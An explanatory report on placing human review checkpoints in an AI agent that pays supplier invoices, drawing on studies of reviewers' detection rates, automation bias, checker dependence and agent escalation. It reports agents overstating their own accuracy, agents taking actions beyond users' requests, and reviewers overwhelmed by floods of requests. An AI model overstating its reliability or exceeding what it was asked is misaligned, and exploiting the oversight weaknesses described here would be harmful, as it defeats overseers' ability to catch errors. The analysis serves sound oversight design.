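A $5 review straight after reading or matching loses money even if the clerk catches every error, though a program that compares the records for a fraction of a cent could still be worthwhile there. The value of reviewing the payment depends on how many earlier errors are still visible, since the clerk may also notice those. If the clerk can catch only errors that arise in operation 5, reviewing the payment looks almost as poor as reviewing after reading or matching.

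The call-back is worth making even if the company has badly overestimated p. One failure in 50 staged changes is compatible with a p as low as 0.001, and at that value the call would still be worth $16.

Wrongly stopped work matters most where nearly all the work is sound. If the clerk mistakenly holds one in 20 sound payments, and each hold costs $30 in phone calls and late fees, w is about $1.50 per review. That adds nearly a third to the cost of a $5 review.

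### Why the riskiest step may be the wrong place

A review of the riskiest operation can be worth less than a review of a safer one, because expected loss is only one part of the formula. Suppose the agent calls a phone number from a fraudster's invoice, and the fraudster confirms the new account. The clerk receives a request that reads "supplier confirmed by phone", just as after an honest call. If a $5 review of this request catches 3% of false changes, it is worth $19. That is less than the $31 for reviewing a mismatch, although the expected loss is 13 times as large. The call-back does better because the clerk gets evidence that the agent didn't supply.

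A review is also worth little if nobody can correct the error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which AI-written answers to review when people have time to check only some of them. They score each answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could correct it, and how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review. Dividing by cost helps rank reviews when review hours are fixed. Subtracting the cost instead shows whether a review is worth doing at all.

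The researchers built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They then simulated a reviewer who could check 144 answers, or 20%. One queue put the riskiest answers first. The other was ranked by the same risk scores combined with how repairable and how serious each error was likely to be.

The simulated reviewer received almost the same number of wrong answers from each queue, with 60.5% and 60.0% of all wrong answers left unchecked. But the reviewer corrected about 43 wrong answers with the risk-only queue and about 102 with the other, leaving 88.1% and 71.6% uncorrected.

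This supports the general point, but the size of the gain means little for real reviewers. No people took part, and fixed rules determined which errors were repairable. The rules counted every wrong number as repairable, because the right one was in the source table, but did not count any answer that overstated the scope of a finding. The ranking also used the type of error, which gave it a strong advantage by design. However, in one run the second queue sent none of the 60 overstated answers to the reviewer, and on average it left more error uncorrected when the researchers weighted errors by severity.

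Park and colleagues give a reviewer no credit for rejecting an answer without correcting it. This is too strict for payments, because a clerk who can't work out what the company owes can still hold the payment, and that prevents most of the loss.

The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because errors are easier to find when they are concentrated in work that already looks doubtful.

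### Why reviewers miss errors

Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The central one, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. The accounts clerks have dealt with their suppliers for years, so they know that a sudden demand from a normally patient one is suspicious. A clerk who joins after the agent takes over may never learn to recognise this.

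Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Such a decline is plausible over several years, but they wrote a position paper, and much of the evidence they cite comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

Another limit is vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, which tends to decline the longer a person watches. Swain and Guttmann (1980) report in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* that inspectors in industrial studies found between 30% and 90% of defects. They found fewer when 1% or less of the items were defective, when they inspected passively, and when each item could have several kinds of defect.

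Approving every payment comes close to these bad conditions. In the illustrative figures, at most about 4% of invoices contain an error by the time they reach the clerk. The clerk only reads a screen, and the error could be a wrong supplier, amount or account, or a duplicate payment. A clerk who reviews mismatches would encounter a wrong decision in one request out of ten, and would know roughly what to look for. The detection rate therefore depends partly on where the company puts the checkpoint.

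Automation bias, or accepting a system's proposals too readily, affects people even when errors are common. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs in experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, and an approval request always shows the reviewer the agent's decision first.

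Much the same happens when people check each other's work. According to Swain and Guttmann, a checker who believes an operator is reliable will often miss an error in plain view. They think a checker takes more care when the operator is a novice. This suggests that the clerk may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves, because its good record gives the clerk a reason to relax.

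### How well people supervise agents

Many organisations already depend on people to catch agents' errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Only a few studies have measured how many errors those people catch.

The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and by default it used to ask the user to approve each command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after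 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study while promoting an automated alternative, a program that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. People protecting their own work would probably do better. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and a wrong supplier with a plausible name would be harder to spot.

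Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied less obvious errors in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each, which a coding agent carried out. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed a visible test in another third, and in the rest had a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

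Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A better test is to enter a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero.

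Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases, and 26 of those ended with correct code, compared with two of the other 36. Skill explains some of the difference, since beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. But the result fits the argument for the call-back, where the clerk also has to obtain evidence that could prove the agent wrong.

In five cases, participants didn't recognise the problem even though the output that revealed it was in front of them. In four others, they recognised the problem but failed to fix it, so the assumption that somebody can repair every noticed error was too optimistic here.

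The detection rate also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single figure for "human review" would be misleading. The rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. Clerks might improve in the same way if they learned which bad payments they had approved, but they may not hear about one for weeks, if at all.

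A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

A better display might help, but the evidence so far is disappointing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch its screen and take over, yet 10 of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the browser showed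 only two.

For the last study, the researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before, by 0.85. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy is still possible. If the result holds, though, the new display reduces the cost of a review, r, much more than it raises the detection rate.

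Data from everyday use show only how often people approve requests. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. That may be right, but users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

Many users also skip the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring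 and stepping in when necessary. That could make sense for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but less sense for supplier payments.

Human review may still help despite these results, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. But the rates from both experiments, 14% and 39%, are well below what a company might assume when it writes "a person approves every payment" into its procedures.

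### What a second checker adds

An obvious response to a low detection rate is to add another reviewer. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, includes estimates for this. It starts with the probability that one checker misses an error:

- 0.10 for a routine check with a checklist or written procedure;
- 0.20 for a routine check without written material;
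- 0.05 for a special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice;
- 0.01 for an active check in which the checker takes measurements.

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of industrial inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. They assumed that the checker can see the error directly and doesn't need to interpret it. Their uncertainty bounds are wide, from 0.05 to 0.5 for a check with written material and from 0.1 to 0.9 for one without.

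The people supervising coding agents missed 61% of silent defects and 86% of dangerous commands, far more than these central estimates suggest. The silent defects required interpretation, which may explain part of the gap, but the dangerous commands did not. The handbook's low miss rate for active checks is more encouraging for the call-back. However, a phone call is not a measurement, and the example assumes a more cautious miss rate of 0.10.

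The estimates also apply only if the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the assembler's meter. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the torque. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, until the inspector approved. Swain and Guttmann regard this as one person working without a check. An analyst who assumed a proper check would have underestimated the probability of failure by a factor of ten. Asking an agent to check its own code is a similar mistake, because the reviewer relies on the party whose work needs checking.

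Two people rarely check independently. The second reviewer may trust the first, or the same feature of an error may mislead both. THERP describes this with five levels of dependence. The formulas below give the probability that the second reviewer misses an error the first has already missed, where k is the probability that the second would miss it when working independently. The right-hand columns are calculated for reviewers who each miss 10% of errors when working alone.

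| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers. Under this assumption, the second checker misses more than half of the errors that get past the first, and the two together miss 5.5% of errors instead of the 1% expected if they were independent. For routine tasks, Swain and Guttmann give no credit for a third checker, who is likely to regard the job as make-work.

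An experiment cited in the handbook gives the general pattern some support. Electronics inspectors found 45% of defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. If the inspections had been independent, they would have found about 25% more in the second. Swain and Guttmann think people in ordinary work would do worse, because these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

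The exact formulas have much less support. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five are versions of one expression, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. THERP sets a at 5% for low, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high dependence, with no documented basis. Analysts have used these values for over 40 years, although the handbook recommended revising them.

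Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of students running a simulated reactor. Their values for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate depends on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the pairs were successive actions by an operator, not an action and its review. The study therefore gives reason to distrust the old values but doesn't provide new ones for checkers.

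Human Reliability (2024) describes a 2021 hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with mandatory double-checking of medicines more than 90% of the time, but truly independent checks took place for only 1% of doses. Where double-checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with medication errors.

Dependence can also arise between a person and a program. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers rejected six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the automated check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, though the numbers are small.

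For the invoice agent, dependence can determine whether a second approver is worth paying. Suppose errors cause an average expected loss of $24 per payment, and the first clerk catches half of them. An independent second clerk of equal skill would catch half of the rest, saving $6 per payment for a review that costs $5. With high dependence, the second clerk would miss 75% of the errors the first missed, and the review would save only $3. In that case, the company would do better to give the second clerk a different job, such as calling the warehouse.

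Swain and Guttmann argue that managers shouldn't do without checkers for fear that people will become careless when they know somebody will check their work. If a checker misses 10% of errors, the operator's error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit. But this argument fails for a poor checker. If a reviewer misses 86% of errors, a 16% rise in the agent's error rate cancels the benefit. A company could easily cause such a rise by testing its agent less thoroughly because "a person approves everything anyway".

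### Two ways to review 1,000 invoices

The company can now compare two arrangements. In the first, a clerk reviews every mismatch in operation 3 and calls the supplier back about every change of bank details in operation 4. In the second, a clerk approves every payment. In the illustrative figures, 1,000 invoices include 100 mismatches and 10 changes of bank details, and the expected loss without any review is $24,000.

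| Arrangement | Reviews | Cost | Losses averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation 3, $5 review, detection 0.6 | 100 | $500 | $3,600 | $3,100 |
| Operation 4, $20 call-back, detection 0.9 | 10 | $200 | $7,200 | $7,000 |
| **Both of these** | **110** | **$700** | **$10,800** | **$10,100** |
| Every payment, $5 approval, detection 0.5 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Every payment, $5 approval, detection 0.1 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,400 | −$2,600 |

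Approving every payment averts $24,000 × d and costs $5,000. It beats the 110 selected reviews only if 24,000d − 5,000 is more than 10,100, so the detection rate d must be above about 0.63. Neither experiment with coding agents found an average rate that high.

The selected reviews do better in this comparison partly because clerks are assumed to detect more errors in them. If the detection rate were the same for both approaches, approving every payment would be better when that rate was above 43%. But the selected reviews are much safer when detection is poor. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would still gain about $1,200, while approving every payment would lose about $1,700.

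Other assumptions favour the blanket approval. It can avert $24,000 only if every kind of error is still visible and repairable at that point, but a clerk who approves a payment before the agent releases it can't see that the agent will send it twice. If approval caught none of the errors that arise in operation 5, it could avert at most $19,000 and would need a detection rate of about 0.79 to beat the selected reviews. Wrongly stopped payments also reduce the benefit of blanket approval, because the clerk sees so many sound ones. With the earlier figure of $1.50 per sound payment, the detection rate it needs rises from 0.63 to about 0.68.

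The cost of each approval also matters. If a clerk's time costs $30 an hour, $5 pays for ten minutes, so approving 1,000 payments would take about 167 hours, compared with 23 hours for the selected reviews. A clerk with that many payments would more likely spend a minute on each. Approval would then cost $500 in total and pay for itself at a detection rate of about 2%. A quick approval may therefore be worth having, provided nobody mistakes it for a careful one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

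The company could also use both arrangements. The selected reviews leave $13,200 of expected losses, so adding a $5 approval of every payment would save money only if it caught more than 38% of the remaining errors. A clerk would already have missed many of those errors, and the approver would probably trust the clerk's review.

All of this depends on detection rates the company doesn't yet know. It can measure them by planting errors in approval requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, with software that blocks the false payments. If the true rate is about 0.6, the company needs roughly 100 planted errors to estimate it to within 0.1. It should plant them sparingly, because clerks who see errors more often than usual are likely to catch a larger share, which would make the measured rate too high.

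## Choosing the points at which the agent stops

The company can use the value of a review to decide which operations a clerk should check, but not when in the run the agent should stop. An error found late takes longer to trace and leaves the agent more work to redo, but if the agent stops often, the clerk spends most of the time looking at sound work.

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in about 60% of runs. If the user checks only at the end and there is an error, they have to look through about five steps on average to find the first mistake, and the agent then has to redo about six. Checking after every step avoids the search but interrupts the user ten times, and in about 60% of runs the user finds no errors.

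### The confirmation-timing model

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this trade-off as a scheduling problem. They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent, on five tasks each, such as turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants mostly followed the same pattern. They checked whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid everything from the faulty step onward. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

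The timing model turns this pattern into an equation. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + A(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i+1, m) + K(m) + E(m, j) + V(m−1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. The terms are:

- C(j), the time the user needs to confirm the state after step j;
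- A(i, j), the chance that all the steps since the last check succeeded, which is the product of their success rates;
- V(j), the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step j;
- F(m), the chance that the first error is at step m, so that every step since the last check succeeded until then;
- D(i+1, m), the time to inspect the steps one by one until the user reaches the faulty one;
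- K(m), the time to tell the agent what went wrong;
- E(m, j), the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j;
- V(m−1), the shortest expected time for the rest of the task from the last good step.

The equation leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop K(m) when they look for the best schedule, because somebody has to correct every error no matter where the checks are.

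The program solves the equation backward from the last step. The user always checks after that step, so the only option before it is to run it and check. One step earlier, there are two options, to check now or wait until the end, and the program keeps the faster one. It works back to the start of the task in this way, reusing the values of V it has already found.

In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. The expected time for the last step alone is V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), or about 1.53 units, because a failure returns the agent to the start of that step. Checking after each of the last two steps would take 3.06 units, while a single check at the end would take 2.39, so the agent should run both steps before it stops.

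In the published solution, the best next check is after step 2 when starting at 1, after step 3 when starting at 2, and after step 5 when starting at 3. Here "start" means the next step to run, the only reading that fits the equation. The agent therefore stops after step 2, right after its two least reliable steps, and again after step 5. It stops after step 3 only if the user finds an error in step 2 and the agent restarts from there. This schedule takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for checks only at the end.

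### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in an online shop, an image editor and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the schedules assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

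Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

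The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. The researchers planted an error in each pair of runs they compared. They also gave each person one separate run without an error so that people wouldn't always expect one. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs.

The experiment also compared the schedules only with checking at the end, which is a weak baseline. The researchers' simulations included a stronger one, in which each step has the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. The best version of this random placement was only slightly slower than the optimised schedule in all three tasks. When the steps are equally reliable, as they were here, the number of checks apparently matters much more than their positions. Task analysis can substantially improve the positions only if the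 steps differ in reliability or cost, as the invoice agent's do.

### Where the assumptions fail

The timing model assumes that the user always recognises a wrong state. This assumption failed even in the first study, where participants didn't identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In three of these, participants saw that the game had gone wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. In the other two, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was unclear whether that counted as wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly note that people's criteria can drift during a task.

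When detection rates are as low as those in the coding experiments, users will miss some errors, and a missed error also sends later searches to the wrong steps. The timing model treats every step before an approved state as correct. If a clerk approves an invoice matched to the wrong supplier and notices something odd at the next check, the search will start after the step that caused the problem.

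The model also assumes that agents never correct their own errors, although they do correct some. An early check is less useful if the agent would have found the error anyway, but this matters less for payments than for code.

Zhou and colleagues fixed the simulated agent's errors and timings in advance to isolate the effect of the checks. A real agent may change its plan after a correction, in which case the program has to recalculate the schedule. The participants also faced no consequences for approving a bad result, and the equation counts only their time.

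### Checks before irreversible operations

Choosing when to check based on time alone can put the check in a very bad place. Suppose an invoice has both a mismatch and new bank details, so the agent performs operations 1 to 5. The clerk takes three minutes to confirm a state and one minute to inspect an operation, and the agent takes one minute to redo an operation. With the illustrative failure rates from the table of expected losses, the fastest schedule has a single check after operation 5 and takes an expected 4.4 minutes. Adding an earlier check raises the expected time to at least 6.8 minutes.

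By the end of operation 5, however, the money has left the account. The expected loss on such an invoice is $870. The 2.4 minutes saved are worth $1.20 if the clerk costs $30 an hour.

The redo term, E(m, j), wrongly assumes that repeating a step repairs it. If the agent repeats a payment, the company pays twice. When an irreversible operation lies between the error and the next check, the term has to include the loss as well as the time. A check just before that operation prevents the loss from every error the clerk catches, while a check just after it prevents almost none. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the redo term to money and risk, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

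It is not always obvious which operation is irreversible. The call-back has to come before the agent updates the supplier file in operation 4.3, unless software blocks all payments to that supplier until the clerk has made the call. The company can change the supplier's bank details back, but if the call-back waits until just before the payment, the agent may already have paid another invoice from the same supplier into the new account.

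An analyst can also make an operation less final. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task permits. The analyst could split operation 5 into preparing the payment order (5.1) and sending it (5.2), so that a clerk or a program can check the exact amount and account before it is sent.

Faster recovery from errors reduces the need for checks. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best schedule had wider gaps between checks when redoing a step took less time. Developers can save restore points, copies of the agent's state from which it can restart, but these don't always help. *RippleCP* (2026) measured the effect of restore points in coding agents. The first saved 100.0 seconds per task. A second, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work but made the task 1.1 seconds slower. Redoing steps quickly and saving restore points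 don't help once a payment has reached a fraudster.

### Using operations as the steps

The timing model needs a list of steps with a success rate for each, and HTA can supply both. The steps in the experiment were actions such as adding an item to a cart. The end of an operation is a better place to stop, because somebody can check the result. If the agent stops halfway through matching, the clerk sees a purchase order without its delivery record and can't tell whether anything is wrong.

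Some developers already use such boundaries. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that improves advertising models in five stages. At the end of each stage, an engineer can approve the work, request changes or end the session. Stopping the invoice agent at every boundary would be wasteful, so the choice of boundaries depends on how valuable a review would be at each one.

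The tree can also shorten the search for an error. Zhou and colleagues expect that users could find errors faster if the display grouped actions into larger chunks. If a run has 40 actions in five operations, the clerk can check the five end states first, then the eight or so actions in the operation that failed.

The best schedule also depends on how success rates vary between steps. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the success rate of steps 6 to 9 to 75% in a 16-step simulation, the best schedule had more checks there. They suggest starting with rates from benchmarks and updating them from experience. If the company treats its early evidence on mismatches as 18 correct decisions and 2 wrong ones, its starting estimate is 90%. If the agent then gets 94 of the next 100 right, the estimate rises to 112/120, or about 93%.

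*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends approval requirements that developers relax as agents prove reliable. This is sensible for mismatches but would be risky for changes of bank details, which are rare and open to new kinds of fraud.

In HTA, the plan determines which operations an invoice needs, so the stops vary between invoices. If 10% of invoices have a mismatch and 1% have new bank details, and the two are independent, about 89% need neither review and 0.1% need both. The company could combine the two reviews in a single stop before payment, but this would make little difference because so few invoices need both.

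### Stops the agent requests itself

A fixed checkpoint stops every case of an operation, including the easy ones. The agent could instead ask for help when it is unsure. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose using both. In their design, the agent sends its requests to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the work, and the orchestrator decides whether a person needs to see them. It can also start a review itself if costs are mounting or the agent is behaving unusually.

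Ordinary software can trigger such stops without relying on the agent's confidence. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, and finds that only 2.78% of them place a person between the language model's output and an external action. One example, which tracks invoice payments, checks for duplicates and compares the model's output with a database, then sends ambiguous cases to a person and waits for a decision.

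The rule for when an agent should ask follows from two costs. If it acts with a probability p of being wrong, and an error costs c, the expected cost is p × c. If it asks, it costs the person r in time. Asking is therefore cheaper when p × c is greater than r, or when p is greater than r/c. With R = c/r, the cost of an error divided by the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

chance of being right < 1 − 1/R

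DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is correct. It is the value-of-review formula again, with a person who notices every error and never stops sound work. The illustrative costs give these thresholds:

| Operation | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | R | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
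|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | $50 | $5 | 10 | 90% |
| 2. Match it to order and delivery | $400 | $5 | 80 | 98.75% |
| 3. Resolve a mismatch | $600 | $5 | 120 | 99.2% |
| 4. Change the supplier's bank details | $40,000 | $20 | 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 5. Release payment | $5,000 | $5 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the first row, a fixed checkpoint loses money because it reviews every reading, but the agent can request a review only when it is likely to save money. If the agent knows that a blurred scan gives it only an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss on that invoice is $10, so it is worth spending $5 to ask.

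The threshold is lower if the person can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for handing a task to a stronger AI model, and the same arithmetic applies to a clerk who makes the decision afresh. If the helper is right with probability q, the agent should hand over the task when its own chance of being right is below q − 1/R. For a mismatch and a clerk who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 99.2% to about 94.2%. Above that, the clerk's time and mistakes cost more than the agent's mistakes.

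### How well agents judge when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four kinds of yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In the main test, the prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, so the researchers could see how the models' choices varied with that accuracy.

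All the models asked less often as accuracy rose, but their defaults differed greatly. GPT-5-mini asked half the time at an accuracy of 53%, Qwen3.5-397B at 81%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. For two models the fitted value was above 100%, so they would probably ask more than half the time even when a prediction was certain. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The prompt did not state any costs, so these defaults are not right or wrong in themselves. But if a company replaces the model in its invoice agent, the number of questions could change sharply even if the rules stay the same.

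When the researchers stated that an error carried four times the penalty of asking, which puts the right threshold for acting without asking at 75%, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 75.8% of the time. This rose to 87.1% when it also reasoned more. Stating the penalties helped the small model Qwen3.5-9B only when combined with reasoning, and the combination raised its score from 62.0% to 78.8%. After the researchers trained that model on worked penalty calculations, it made almost no mistakes.

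The trained model still needed somebody to supply the accuracy figure. Without one, it made up an estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Knowing the chance of being right is evidently much harder than calculating the threshold. Across all eight models, 66% of the self-estimates the researchers inferred were too high. Current models may well do better, but the invoice agent needs far more precision than these tests required. To act on a threshold of 99.95%, it has to distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in 10,000, and the company would need thousands of test cases to verify that it can.

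In Shaikh's simulation of overconfidence, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the cases the weaker agent would get wrong looked like successes. The agent also handed over 37% of cases instead of 47%, so a manager who watched only the number of handoffs might have thought the agent was improving.

A false change of bank details is probably this kind of case, since a competent fraudster will make the request look ordinary. The call-back should therefore remain a fixed checkpoint. Requests suit operations 1 to 3 better, where errors do less harm and the agent can often detect signs of trouble, such as a blurred scan or two suppliers with similar names. They also suit operation 3.2, where the agent needs a fact that only the buyer or the warehouse has.

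### Limiting the number of questions

An agent that can ask freely may ask too many questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models an interruption budget, a hard limit on questions per task, in four customer-service settings. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

The researchers measured the burden on users with an attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking.

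| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total points, but much of that total didn't depend on asking, so the last column is the fairer measure. With a single question, the agents kept only half the benefit of asking. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%.

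The quality of the questions varied even more. In a telephone-support setting with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of points.

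These results come from simulated users, who don't get tired or annoyed, although two human annotators' judgments of which conversations were more tiring mostly matched the attention cost. Once an agent had used up its budget, it went ahead without asking. An invoice agent should instead leave the payment on hold until the next day. Confirmations that the rules required did not count toward the budget, and the company should exempt its call-backs too.

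*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives another reason to limit requests to reviewers. In its mathematical model, reviewers tire as requests increase, so beyond some point, more requests make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with requests before sending a harmful one. The study involved no human reviewers, and its result depends on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire.

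### Direct tests of placement

No published study appears to have compared AI agent checkpoints chosen by HTA or cognitive task analysis with checkpoints chosen another way. The claim that task analysis is a better way to choose them than a list of action types therefore depends on indirect evidence.

The closest experiments compare other ways of arranging oversight. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. This is mildly encouraging for an analysis that settles goals and the order of steps before the agent starts, and it suggests that a good plan may prevent errors more reliably than a reviewer catches them.

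Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to a list of action types. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action individually. Others set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

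The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, so the checkpoints were mostly in the right places. Better placement would not have helped much unless it also made people more likely to notice the problem.

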